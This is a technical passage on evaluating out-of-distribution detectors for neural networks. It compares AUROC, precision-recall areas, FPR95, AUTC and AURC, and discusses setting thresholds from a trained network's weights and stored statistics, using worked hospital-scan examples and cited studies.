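The detector and its threshold are the same in every row. With an OOD share of 1%, 1,000 scans include 10 bad ones, and the detector rejects about 6 of them together with about 50 good ones. Most rejections are false alarms because good scans far outnumber bad ones.

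Accuracy rises as precision falls. At an OOD share of 1%, accuracy is 95%, but a detector that accepted every scan would reach 99%. Accuracy stays constant as the OOD share changes only if A equals R. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) includes a small example of this, with a classifier that labels about 60% of each group correctly. When the data changed from 10 positives and 10 negatives to 5 positives and 15 negatives, precision fell from 60% to 33% while accuracy stayed at 60%. Saito and Rehmsmeier took this as a sign that accuracy misses the poorer performance, but accuracy would have changed too if the two rates had differed.

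The chance baseline for the area under the precision-recall curve also depends on p. A detector that scores at random rejects the same share of OOD and in-distribution inputs, so its precision is p at every threshold. Saito and Rehmsmeier give baselines of 0.5 for equal groups and 0.09 for one positive to ten negatives. An area of 0.27 is therefore worse than chance when 50% of inputs are OOD and much better than chance when 1% are. The baseline for AUROC is always 0.5.

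*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a medical example with similar numbers. When the share of positive cases fell from 50% to 5%, AUROC stayed at 0.934, but average precision (a common way to compute the area under the precision-recall curve) fell from 0.918 to 0.463.

### A mistaken claim about precision-recall areas

AUROC is insensitive to class imbalance, but at least one paper on OOD detection claims the opposite. *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (Gangal, Arora and colleagues, 2019), which studies requests that fall outside what a dialogue system can do, cites Davis and Goadrich and says that the area under the precision-recall curve is, unlike AUROC, "insensitive to class imbalance".

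Davis and Goadrich do not support the claim. They recommended precision-recall curves for very unequal groups because precision changes with the number of negatives. When negatives greatly outnumber positives, a large change in the number of false alarms can barely change the false positive rate, which is the number of false alarms divided by the number of negatives. Precision shows the change clearly because it compares false alarms with correct detections. Gangal and colleagues may have read "more informative under imbalance" as "unaffected by imbalance".

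The mistake makes some of their results easy to misread. One of their datasets, SNIPS, contains seven kinds of request. In one version, they kept enough kinds to cover at least 75% of the training requests and treated the rest as OOD. In another, they kept enough to cover at least 25%. If the test requests have a similar mix, at most a quarter of them are OOD in the first version and up to three quarters in the second. A random detector could therefore have a much larger precision-recall area in the second version. Someone who thought imbalance didn't affect the area might conclude that OOD requests were easier to detect in that version.

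The false positive rate that Gangal and colleagues describe also depends on p. They set the threshold so that the detector rejects 95% of OOD inputs, and they define the rate as the fraction of rejected inputs that are ID, which is 1 minus precision. In the normal example, this would be 28% with an OOD share of 50% and 77% with a share of 10%. The usual false positive rate, the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects, would be 36% in both cases. If they computed the usual rate, only their description is wrong.

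In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is a better measure than AUROC when groups differ in size. They found it in 424 papers, of which 167 gave no source and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The paper most often wrongly cited for it, with 144 citations, is evidently Davis and Goadrich's, which recommended the precision-recall curve for such data but did not say that the area under it is the better measure.

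### Which area to prefer when OOD inputs are rare

An area that changes with p, such as the area under the precision-recall curve, is not necessarily a worse measure. A hospital with few OOD scans has good reason to care about false alarms, and AUROC can be high even when many of the alarms are false. Davis and Goadrich give the example of two cancer-detection algorithms tested on data with very few positives. The algorithms' ROC curves were close together and looked nearly ideal, but the precision-recall curves showed that one algorithm was clearly better and that both could be much improved.

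For a fixed number of positives and negatives, Davis and Goadrich proved that one ROC curve lies on or above another everywhere if and only if the same is true of the precision-recall curves. The detector with the larger area under one type of curve can therefore have the smaller area under the other only when the curves cross. In an invented case with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one ranking has an AUROC of 0.813 and a precision-recall area of 0.514, while the other has an AUROC of 0.875 and a precision-recall area of 0.038. The first ranking places more than half of the positives near the top. If the positives were OOD scans and the hospital had time to review only a few dozen scans, it would do better with the first ranking despite its lower AUROC.

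Saito and Rehmsmeier object mostly to how people read ROC curves. They argue that readers draw wrong conclusions from a high specificity, which in OOD detection is the ID acceptance rate. A reader who sees an acceptance rate of 95% may not think about how many false alarms the other 5% produce. Saito and Rehmsmeier prefer precision-recall curves because these show directly what share of positive predictions will be correct.

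McDermott and colleagues looked at what each area rewards. With OOD as the positive class and t drawn at random from the OOD scores, their first theorem states that

AUROC = 1 − E[1 − A(t)]

and

area under the precision-recall curve = 1 − (1 − p) × E[(1 − A(t)) / P(h(x) > t)],

where P(h(x) > t) is the share of all inputs, ID and OOD, that score above t. Both formulas average the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected. The second divides each term by the share of all inputs rejected, which is small at high thresholds, so false alarms among the highest-scoring inputs count for more.

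Ranked from highest score to lowest, the nine scans are OOD, OOD, ID, OOD, ID, OOD, ID, ID and ID. AUROC and average precision are both 0.85. Swapping the third and fourth scans, or the fifth and sixth, corrects one of the 20 pairs and raises AUROC to 0.90. Average precision rises to 0.92 with the first swap but only to 0.89 with the second. McDermott and colleagues prove that, whether or not positives are rare, AUROC gives every such correction equal weight, while average precision gives more weight to those nearer the top. They conclude that the choice between the two metrics should depend on which mistakes matter, not on class imbalance alone.

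They recommend AUROC for comparing models when nobody knows how people will use them, and when a missed positive is very harmful, as in cancer screening. They recommend the area under the precision-recall curve when false alarms are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when a laboratory selects a few molecules for costly experiments.

The concern about fairness comes from another theorem, which applies to data with two subgroups where positives are very rare in one. Under certain conditions, the single correction that most increases the area under the precision-recall curve will almost always be in the other subgroup. In a hospital, developers who select detectors by this area might improve them mainly for a department with many faulty scans and neglect one with few.

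The evidence for this effect is stronger in simulation than in real data. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with 5% and 1% positives, and found that optimising the precision-recall area favoured the 5% group. Under their more realistic procedure, it lowered AUROC for the 1% group. On four real datasets, results were mixed when the groups had similar shares of positives, and the effect grew as the shares diverged. The theorem assumes that scores in the low-share group are perfectly calibrated probabilities, which few OOD detectors provide.

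Richardson and colleagues address the worry about false alarms differently, by computing the area under only the part of the ROC curve where the detector wrongly rejects at most 10% of negatives. In their simulation, two classifiers with equal AUROC differed clearly on this partial area, because one was better among the highest scores. The partial area still did not depend on the share of positives. The precision-recall area does, and they tried to remove this dependence by subtracting the random baseline, dividing by it, and rescaling the result to a range from 0 to 1. None of these worked, because the effect of the share differs from one classifier to another.

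Later papers disagree. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) finds no grounds for calling AUROC misleading when positives are rare, and explains that precision-recall areas are lower because they measure something else. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data* (2024) chooses AUROC partly because of McDermott and colleagues' argument. *VAE-Inf* (2026) still cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the view that the precision-recall area is more informative under severe imbalance.

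*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) uses average precision to choose between models that screen for a rare heart-rhythm disorder, because a screening tool works with the top of the ranking. It also reports AUROC and warns that average precision cannot be compared between datasets with different shares of positives. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both measures because its goal is to detect as many positives as possible while limiting the share of false alarms among the detections.

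To compute the precision-recall area, a benchmark's author must choose an OOD share, which may be quite different from the user's unknown p. A published operating point is easier to adapt. Suppose a benchmark reports that a detector accepts 95% of ID inputs and rejects 64% of OOD inputs. A hospital that expects 5% of its scans to be OOD can use the precision formula to calculate that about 40% of the scans the detector rejects would be OOD. It cannot convert a published precision-recall area to its own OOD share without the rest of the curve.

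### When the score distributions change

The proof of independence holds only if the scores within each group keep the same distribution when p changes. Richardson and colleagues ensured this in their simulation by drawing positive and negative scores from fixed distributions. In practice, whatever changes the OOD share often changes the inputs too.

Webb and Ting (2005) raised this objection in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance Under Varying Class Distributions*. They warned that ROC curves may not predict performance under a new class mix when a class contains subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates, or when an input's class is a consequence of its features. Fawcett and Flach replied in the same journal that these concerns apply mainly to one type of problem, and that there are real problems of another type, in which the class produces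 the features and ROC analysis can be expected to hold.

OOD inputs nearly always include subclasses. Suppose a hospital has 950 ID scans and 50 OOD scans, of which 25 are heart scans and 25 are T2-weighted brain scans. Scores in each group are normal with standard deviation 1, and the means are 0 for ID scans, 3 for heart scans and 1 for T2-weighted scans. AUROC is 0.98 for the heart scans alone, 0.76 for the T2-weighted scans alone, and 0.87, the average, for both together. If a new technician then adds 100 more T2-weighted scans, the OOD share rises from 5% to about 14%, and AUROC falls to 0.80 because T2-weighted scans now make up most of the OOD inputs. Adding 100 OOD scans split evenly between the two types would have raised the OOD share just as much but left AUROC at 0.87.

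The ID group can change in the same way. Like the acceptance rate, AUROC is an average over the classes of ID inputs, so a clinic with more Alzheimer's patients may get a different AUROC even if its OOD scans are the same.

In Webb and Ting's other situation, people define OOD by a property of the input. For example, a hospital might count a scan as OOD if its blur exceeds a limit. If patients start to move more during scans, more scans exceed the limit, and many of those below it become more blurred too. The score distribution of the ID scans then changes together with p, and the old ROC curve may no longer apply.

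Begon and Geurts describe a case closer to the one Fawcett and Flach defend. They assume that each input comes from one of two fixed distributions, ID or OOD. Changing only how often inputs come from each doesn't change either distribution, so the proof applies exactly. The detector must also score each input separately, because if its scores depended on the other inputs in a batch, adding more OOD inputs could change the scores of the ID ones.

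### Separating the two reasons for AUROC

Begon and Geurts gave the missing threshold and the unknown OOD share as reasons for preferring AUROC, but the two have different consequences for FPR95. On the ROC curve, FPR95 is 1 minus the height at the point where the detector wrongly rejects 5% of ID inputs. The OOD share p does not move any point on the curve, so it cannot change FPR95.

| Measure | Does it change with p? | Does it require a threshold? |
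|---|---|---|
| AUROC | no | no |
| FPR95 | no | yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | yes | no |
| Precision or accuracy at 95% ID acceptance | yes | yes |

The unknown OOD share is therefore a reason to prefer AUROC to precision-based measures, but not to FPR95. The only objection to FPR95 is that, however low it is, a user without ID inputs does not know which threshold reaches the operating point it describes. AUROC does not describe any single operating point, and two detectors with the same AUROC can have quite different operating points.

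Computing AUROC also requires scores from both in-distribution and OOD inputs, with a label for each input. A benchmark's creator has this data, but a hospital that has only the network cannot calculate AUROC or FPR95 for its own scans. It can rely on published values, but those were measured on OOD inputs that a researcher chose, which may be easier or harder to detect than the faulty scans the hospital receives.

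## What the area under the ROC curve does not tell a user

A hospital can tell from an AUROC of 0.92 how well a detector ranks scans, regardless of what share of them is OOD. To use the detector, the hospital also needs a threshold, which it cannot determine from the AUROC.

### Changing the scale of the scores

If a developer replaces every score h(x) with g(h(x)), where g is a strictly increasing function, each pair of inputs keeps its order and ties remain ties. AUROC is the share of correctly ranked pairs, so it stays the same. The ROC curve also stays the same, because rejecting the inputs with g(h(x)) > g(t) means rejecting exactly those with h(x) > t, but the threshold for each point on the curve changes from t to g(t).

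In the normal example, the threshold for accepting 95% of ID inputs is 1.645. If the developer maps the scores into the range from 0 to 1 with g(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the threshold becomes 0.838. With g(s) = eˢ, it becomes 5.18. Adding a constant to all the scores can move it to any number. None of these changes affects the AUROC, so an AUROC of 0.92 is compatible with any threshold.

This invariance is useful in a benchmark, where researchers may want to compare a score based on probabilities with one based on distances. But it also means that a user without ID inputs could not set a threshold even with the full ROC curve.

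### Two detectors with the same area

Detectors with the same area can also have different operating points. The detector in the normal example is "narrow", because its OOD scores have a standard deviation of only 1. A "wide" detector has the same ID score distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but its OOD scores are normal with mean 4.47 and standard deviation 3. A random OOD score minus a random ID score then has mean 4.47 and variance 10, so the AUROC is Φ(4.47/√10), or 0.92, the same as for the narrow detector.

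| ID acceptance rate | Threshold | OOD rejection rate, narrow | OOD rejection rate, wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.326 | 37% | 76% |
| 95% | 1.645 | 64% | 83% |
| 90% | 1.282 | 76% | 86% |
| 80% | 0.842 | 88% | 89% |
| 70% | 0.524 | 93% | 91% |
| 50% | 0 | 98% | 93% |

The wide detector gives many OOD inputs very high scores, which helps when it must accept nearly all ID inputs. It also gives more of them very low scores, with 7% below the ID mean of 0, compared with 2% for the narrow detector. The two ROC curves cross where both detectors accept 78% of ID inputs.

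Which detector is better depends on the hospital's target. If the hospital accepts 95% of its good scans, the wide detector catches about 41 of the 50 bad ones and the narrow detector about 32. If it catches 95% of the bad scans, the wide detector wrongly rejects 68% of the good ones and the narrow detector 36%.

In *Measuring classifier performance*, Hand (2009) expects ROC curves to cross often, because researchers tend to improve a classifier in small steps and compare similar versions, whose curves seldom lie entirely above one another. Hand cites a 1998 comparison of various classifiers by Provost and colleagues, in which a single classifier was best along the whole curve on only one of ten datasets.

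### An objection based on the cost of errors

Crossing curves were a well-known problem. Hand raised a further objection, that AUROC implicitly weights the two kinds of error differently for each classifier. Applied to OOD detection, the argument runs as follows:

1. Correct decisions cost nothing. Rejecting an ID input costs c₀ and accepting an OOD input costs c₁, no matter how far the score is from the threshold.
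2. The user chooses the threshold with the lowest expected cost. Only the ratio of the costs matters for this choice, so let c = c₀/(c₀ + c₁). In units of c₀ + c₁, the expected cost per input is c(1 − p)(1 − A(t)) + (1 − c)p(1 − R(t)). At the best threshold, the probability that an input with exactly that score is OOD equals c.
3. The user rarely knows c precisely, and so averages the lowest expected cost over all values of c, giving more weight to the more plausible ones.
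4. One particular set of weights turns this average into 2p(1 − p)(1 − AUROC). It weights each threshold by how often the detector gives that score, counting ID and OOD inputs together. Ranking detectors by AUROC is the same as ranking them by this average.
5. These weights depend on the detector's scores, so they imply different beliefs about c for different detectors. But the cost of missing a bad scan depends on the hospital, not on the detector it happens to be testing.

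In Step 2, the best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a bad scan than to review a good one. If 5% of a hospital's scans are OOD, the narrow detector's threshold of 1.645 is best when a miss is about 5.2 times as bad as an unnecessary review. A hospital that considers a miss 50 times as bad should set a lower threshold.

The difference in weights can be large. Suppose half of all inputs are OOD, and consider the values of c for which neither error is more than three times as serious as the other. These values receive 27% of the weight with the narrow detector and 67% with a weaker detector whose OOD scores have mean 1 instead of 2. Hand compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

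As an alternative, Hand proposes the H measure, which uses the same weights for every classifier. By default the weights follow the density 6c(1 − c), which is highest when both errors cost the same and falls to zero at the extremes. Hand calls this default arbitrary and recommends that users who know about their costs also report a version based on that knowledge. He also acknowledges that the H measure depends on how common each class is, so a user who uses it to avoid the problem with AUROC has to know the OOD share p.

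In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) accept the derivation but reject the second premise. They argue that users may not know how to find the best threshold, and that a threshold that is best on validation data may not be best on new data. The premise is even less realistic for users without ID inputs, because they cannot estimate the probability that an input with a given score is OOD.

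Flach and colleagues instead imagine a user who picks an input at random and uses its score as the threshold. They combine the costs and the OOD share into one number z between 0 and 1, so that the loss is z(1 − A(t)) + (1 − z)(1 − R(t)), and treat all values of z as equally likely. If the randomly chosen input is equally likely to be ID or OOD, then

expected loss = (1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4.

The user's beliefs about costs are now the same for every detector, so Hand's objection no longer applies. The expected loss is 0.29 for both the narrow and the wide detector. Even a detector with perfect ranking has an expected loss of 0.25, because a random threshold is usually a poor one.

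In one of their small examples, three ID scans score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and two OOD scans score 0.8 and 0.9. A threshold can divide these scans in six ways, including rejecting all of them and accepting all of them. The AUROC is 1, but only one of the six divisions makes no errors, and the average loss over the six is 7/24, or about 0.29.

Both derivations are correct, so the dispute is about how people set thresholds. Hand's user finds the best threshold for any costs, while the user in the reply sets it almost blindly. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) recommend choosing how to set the threshold according to what the user knows about the operating conditions, and comparing the resulting expected losses. A hospital that has to accept 95% of good scans matches neither user. It would do better with the wide detector, although both detectors have the same expected loss in the reply.

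### Restricting the area to a range

AUROC is also the average OOD rejection rate over all ID acceptance rates from 0 to 100%, weighted equally. Half of the weight falls on acceptance rates below 50%, where the detector rejects more than half of the good scans. Those rates would be useless to a hospital that cannot review that many. The partial AUROC covers only a chosen range, such as the acceptance rates of 90% or more that Richardson and colleagues used.

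Dividing the partial area by the width of the range gives the average OOD rejection rate over that range. For acceptance rates of 90% or more, this average is 0.59 for the narrow detector and 0.82 for the wide one, a difference that the full area does not show.

The result depends on the chosen range, however. A hospital that must catch at least 90% of its bad scans would look at the part of the curve where the OOD rejection rate is at least 90%, and the narrow detector is better throughout that part. Reporting only one of these partial areas would make one detector look clearly superior.

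Increasing transformations leave partial areas unchanged too, so a partial area gives no clue to the threshold either.

### The Area Under the Threshold Curve

*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) criticises AUROC for ignoring how far apart the ID and OOD scores are. An AUROC of 1 requires only that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly. If the highest ID score is 0.49 and the lowest OOD score is 0.51, a small error in the threshold can cause many wrong decisions, whereas with scores of 0.1 and 0.9 a wide range of thresholds works.

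Their alternative, the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC), assumes scores between 0 and 1. It averages the two error rates over all thresholds in that range:

AUTC = ½ × [∫₀¹ (1 − A(t)) dt + ∫₀¹ (1 − R(t)) dt].

Lower AUTC values are better. The AUTC is 0 if all ID inputs score 0 and all OOD inputs score 1, and it is 1 if these scores are reversed. Like AUROC, it does not depend on the proportion of inputs that are OOD.

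The formula has a simpler form. A detector wrongly rejects an ID input with score s at every threshold from 0 up to s, so that input contributes s to its integral. The detector wrongly accepts an OOD input with score s at every threshold from s to 1, so that input contributes 1 − s. Therefore

AUTC = (mean ID score + 1 − mean OOD score) / 2.

The AUTC thus depends only on the difference between the two means. In the debate about AUROC, Flach and colleagues noted that if the threshold is drawn uniformly from the score range, instead of being set to the score of a random input, the expected loss depends on the mean score of each class. With equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, that expected loss is the AUTC.

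In the earlier ROC example, the five ID scans have a mean score of 0.132 and the four OOD scans have a mean of 0.305, so the AUTC is (0.132 + (1 − 0.305))/2, or 0.41. This is not much better than the 0.5 that a detector would get if it gave both groups the same mean, although the AUROC is 0.85.

This is partly because of the scale of the scores. With only two classes, the softmax score can never exceed 0.5. Doubling every score spreads them over the full range and improves the AUTC to 0.33. A function that rises steeply between 0.08 and 0.12 and is nearly flat elsewhere would bring the AUTC close to 0.20, while one that squeezed all scores into a tiny interval would bring it close to 0.5. None of these changes affects how any two inputs are ranked. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list this sensitivity as a limitation of the AUTC. For unbounded scores such as distances, the AUTC depends on how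 the researcher converts them to the range 0 to 1.

To show what AUROC does not measure, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated nine detectors in three groups, with nearly identical AUROC within each group. One detector had an AUROC above 95% but the worst AUTC of the nine. The researchers then compared two real detectors trained on CIFAR-10. ODIN softens the softmax probabilities and slightly alters each input before scoring it. SNGP uses a network designed to become less certain as inputs move away from its training data. The table also gives their FPR95. LSUN is a collection of photographs of scenes.

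| OOD dataset | AUROC, ODIN | AUROC, SNGP | AUTC, ODIN | AUTC, SNGP | FPR95, ODIN | FPR95, SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.11% | 97.38% | 0.336 | 0.264 | 4.30% | 14.11% |
| LSUN | 97.89% | 99.09% | 0.352 | 0.161 | 11.40% | 5.02% |
| SVHN | 89.90% | 99.06% | 0.404 | 0.183 | 50.92% | 4.95% |

On Tiny ImageNet, ODIN has a better AUROC than SNGP but a worse AUTC. ODIN misses far fewer OOD images at 95% acceptance, so AUROC is the better guide in this case. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues then lowered each detector's threshold, using a separate OOD dataset to help choose the new one. For each detector, the share of OOD images missed changed most on the dataset with the highest AUTC, which was SVHN for ODIN and Tiny ImageNet for SNGP. But those datasets also had each detector's lowest AUROC, so the experiment does not show that AUTC predicts sensitivity to the threshold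 better than AUROC does. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues leave open whether more separation leads to more robust detection.

They recommend reporting the two halves of the AUTC separately, partly because one error may matter more than the other. For a user without ID inputs, the ID half is also useful because it equals the mean ID score, and the share of ID inputs that score above a threshold t is at most that mean divided by t. SNGP's mean ID score was 0.0285, so a threshold of 0.57 is guaranteed to accept at least 95% of inputs from the same distribution. ODIN's mean was 0.45, too high for the same calculation to give a threshold below 1. However, a developer who can publish the mean could just as easily publish the 95% threshold, which would be more useful.

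### Detection and the decisions it serves

All these measures count an OOD input as an error if the detector accepts it, even when the classifier would have handled it correctly. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues that this evaluation does not match its purpose. Most papers on OOD detection say their goal is to prevent a classifier's mistakes, but they test whether the detector recognises inputs from another dataset. When the images change but the classes stay the same, which inputs count as outliers is also partly a matter of opinion.

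Jaeger and colleagues propose the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) instead. Coverage is the share of all inputs that the detector accepts, and risk is the share of accepted inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The AURC averages the risk over all thresholds, so lower is better.

The nine scans can show how the AURC and the AUROC disagree. Suppose that the OOD scans at 0.12 and 0.27 are brain scans from an unfamiliar scanner, which the classifier diagnoses correctly, and that those at 0.38 and 0.45 are heart scans, for which any answer is wrong. Suppose also that the classifier misdiagnoses the ID scan at 0.08. Accepting the scans one at a time, from the lowest score to the highest, gives an average risk, or AURC, of 0.19. If the detector instead gave the misdiagnosed scan a score of 0.40, the three errors would have the three highest scores. The AURC would improve to 0.08, the best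 possible value for these scans, but the AUROC would worsen from 0.85 to 0.70.

A hospital would prefer the second ranking if it wants fewer wrong diagnoses, and the first if it wants to find out which scanners produce unfamiliar images. When OOD inputs come from classes the network never learned, Jaeger and colleagues suggest leaving misclassified ID inputs out of the evaluation to keep it focused on the new classes.

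Which scores look best depends on how they are evaluated. Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from four research fields on changes ranging from corrupted images to unseen classes, and the plain softmax score did best overall. AURC also has drawbacks when the setting is unknown. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the OOD share p, because p affects the error rate among accepted inputs. It also averages over thresholds, and Jaeger and colleagues note that some uses call for a single operating point.

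### The choice of OOD test data

AUROC does not depend on the number of OOD inputs, but it can vary greatly with the kind of OOD input. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained networks on three image datasets and tested them on OOD images from seven, excluding pairs of datasets that shared too many classes. For their CIFAR-10 network, the softmax score had an AUROC of 95.0% on images of house numbers and 74.3% on photographs of celebrity faces.

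The best score also changed with the test data. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the softmax score beat the Mahalanobis score on images from CIFAR-10 (78.1% to 75.3%) but did worse on house numbers (80.7% to 88.1%). No method beat another on all 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. The Mahalanobis score did better than ODIN on 12 pairs when the networks learned from all the training data, but on only 3 when they learned from a tenth of it.

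Tajwar and colleagues constructed two small datasets to show that such reversals are not merely due to implementation details. Each dataset has two ID classes of points in a plane. In the first, the OOD points lie far beyond the ID points on one side, well away from the boundary between the classes. The classifier is more confident about them than about any ID point, so the softmax score has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 100%. In the second, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, next to a few stray ID points, and the AUROC is 100% for the softmax score and 32.5% for the distance score. Both approaches classify the ID test points perfectly in both datasets, so a user could not detect the failure from ID accuracy.

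More recent detectors have the same problem. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) compares nine methods based on CLIP, a widely used vision-language model. The table shows the AUROC of three of them. NegLabel and CLIPN use additional labels or prompts intended for OOD images, and need no ID images from the user. NegPrompt learns such prompts from 16 ID images per class.

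| Test data | NegLabel | CLIPN | NegPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with common OOD datasets | 94.83% | 93.76% | 92.73% |
| ImageNet with hard OOD datasets | 70.44% | 82.51% | 76.91% |
| ImageNet-X | 72.15% | 77.08% | 80.95% |
| Wildlife photographs | 78.74% | 61.60% | 57.62% |
| Satellite images | 53.73% | 55.89% | 56.33% |

Only the OOD images differ between the first two rows, yet NegLabel's AUROC drops by 24 points and its rank falls from first to third among the nine methods. In the other rows, the ID images change too. ImageNet-X splits closely related ImageNet classes between ID and OOD. For example, dalmatians are ID and Great Pyrenees dogs are OOD. NegPrompt was the best method on ImageNet-X and the worst on wildlife photographs. On satellite images, none of the nine methods reached an AUROC of 57%, although all of them had exceeded 90% with the common OOD datasets.

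## Setting a threshold from the trained network alone

A hospital that has a trained network but no scans can still read the network's weights and the other numbers saved with them. These numbers contain some information about the ID data from training, and researchers have used them to build scores that rank inputs well. Setting the threshold is harder because it requires the 0.95-quantile of the ID scores.

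Few detectors are sample-free, even if their names suggest it. *Prototype Fusion* describes its detector as "training-free", but the detector needs labelled ID inputs. Barkley and Culbertson (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested two "label-free" detectors on 59 combinations of a pretrained model and a task. These detectors need no labels, but the user must still fit them to features of unlabelled inputs. When Begon and Geurts reviewed earlier work in 2021, they found only two scores that a user could compute without data: the softmax score, and ODIN with its default settings.

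### What a network retains of its training data

A classifier with K classes computes K raw outputs, or logits, z₁ to z_K, and the softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Training usually lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability of the correct class. The derivative of this loss with respect to the logit z_j is p_j − y_j, where y_j is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If a scan labelled "normal" gets 70% for "normal" and 30% for "Alzheimer's", the derivatives are −0.3 and 0.3, so training raises the first logit and lowers the second. The derivatives approach zero only as the probabilities approach 100% and 0%, so a well-trained network gives confident outputs on most ID inputs.

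Begon and Geurts note that this argument requires an accurate network. If a network is too small for its task, training can stop improving it while its outputs on ID inputs are still uncertain.

Many image networks also contain batch-normalization layers, which store statistics of the training data. Inside such a network, each layer produces a number of channels, and each channel is a grid of values (activations) computed from different parts of the image. A batch-normalization layer standardises every activation z in a channel:

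y = (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε),

where μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the layer computes the mean and variance from the current batch of images and keeps a running average of both. After training, it uses these averages for every new input. Anyone who downloads the network therefore also gets the approximate mean and variance of thousands of internal values over the original training images. Transformers, the design behind most recent large models, generally use another kind of normalization that stores no such averages.

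### Scores from outputs, weights and stored statistics

Begon and Geurts compared 18 scores, all meant to be low on ID inputs. The table gives the main ones. In the formulas, u is the feature vector that enters the last layer, k is the predicted class, and w_k is the last layer's weight vector for that class. M and S are the mean and standard deviation of y over one channel for a single image.

| Score | Formula | Range |
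|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability (the softmax score) | 1 − max p_j | 0 to 1 − 1/K |
| Entropy | −Σ p_j log p_j | 0 to log K |
| Temperature-1000 | maximum probability after dividing all logits by 1,000 | at most 1 − 1/K |
| Angle | 1 − cosine of the angle between u and w_k | 0 to 1 |
| Departure from stored means | average of M² over channels | 0 upwards |
| Departure from stored deviations | average of (S − 1)² over channels | 0 upwards |

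Entropy depends on both the largest probability and how the network spreads the remainder over the other classes. The angle score comes from the predicted class's logit, which is the length of w_k times the length of u times the cosine of the angle between them, plus a constant. A confident output needs a large logit, so ID features should be long and point in nearly the same direction as w_k, but the angle score measures only the direction.

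The departure scores compare one image with the stored statistics. If the statistics describe ID inputs well, M should be close to 0 and S close to 1.

No single score was best everywhere, so Begon and Geurts added 14 of them together. The scores have very different scales, and a plain sum would mostly reflect the largest ones. The natural remedy is to subtract each score's ID mean and divide by its ID standard deviation, but these are unknown. They used random noise instead, feeding the network images whose pixels were uniform random numbers. If μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of score h_i on this noise, the sum is

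H(x) = Σ (h_i(x) − μ_i) / σ_i.

The noise does not have to resemble ID data. It only has to put the scores on roughly comparable scales.

### How well these scores rank inputs

Begon and Geurts tested three network architectures (ResNet-50, WideResNet-40 and DenseNet-121) with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet as ID data. For the two CIFAR datasets, they trained each architecture three times and averaged the results. The OOD inputs included house numbers (SVHN), handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, photographs from Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, and random noise. The table gives some of the AUROC values from their supplement. Its last row is a comparison they call supervised, in which a simple classifier uses half of the ID and OOD images to learn how to combine the scores.

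| Score | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, against SVHN | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, against Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121, against Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50, against SVHN | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50, against Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 91.9% | 87.1% | 85.5% | 76.7% | 77.3% |
| Entropy | 92.5% | 87.5% | 85.7% | 73.6% | 72.9% |
| Temperature-1000 | 93.1% | 88.7% | 83.5% | 84.6% | 78.0% |
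| Angle | 93.4% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 75.7% | 80.5% |
| Departure from means | 80.3% | 34.2% | 42.7% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Departure from deviations | 96.5% | 55.0% | 60.3% | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Sum | 97.8% | 88.9% | 83.5% | 93.0% | 76.9% |
| Supervised | 99.8% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 99.0% | 79.2% |

Scores based on confidence and angle work fairly well throughout. They do worse on CIFAR-100, where the networks classify only 74% to 78% of ID images correctly, compared with 94% on CIFAR-10. This fits the argument that ID inputs get low scores only if the network is accurate.

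The departure scores are far less reliable. They detect noise almost perfectly on CIFAR-10 networks, but Tiny ImageNet photographs often match the stored statistics more closely than the ID test images do. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet-50, the ranking is almost completely reversed, which is odd for two collections of similar photographs. A version of the deviation score computed from the pixels alone also had an AUROC of only 6.9% there, so at least part of the cause must lie in the images or their preparation. Reversing the score would correct the ranking, but a user without labelled inputs would not know to do so.

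The sum protects against such failures but is not always the best choice. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet-121, the angle score alone did 6 points better than the sum with Tiny ImageNet as the out-of-distribution data.

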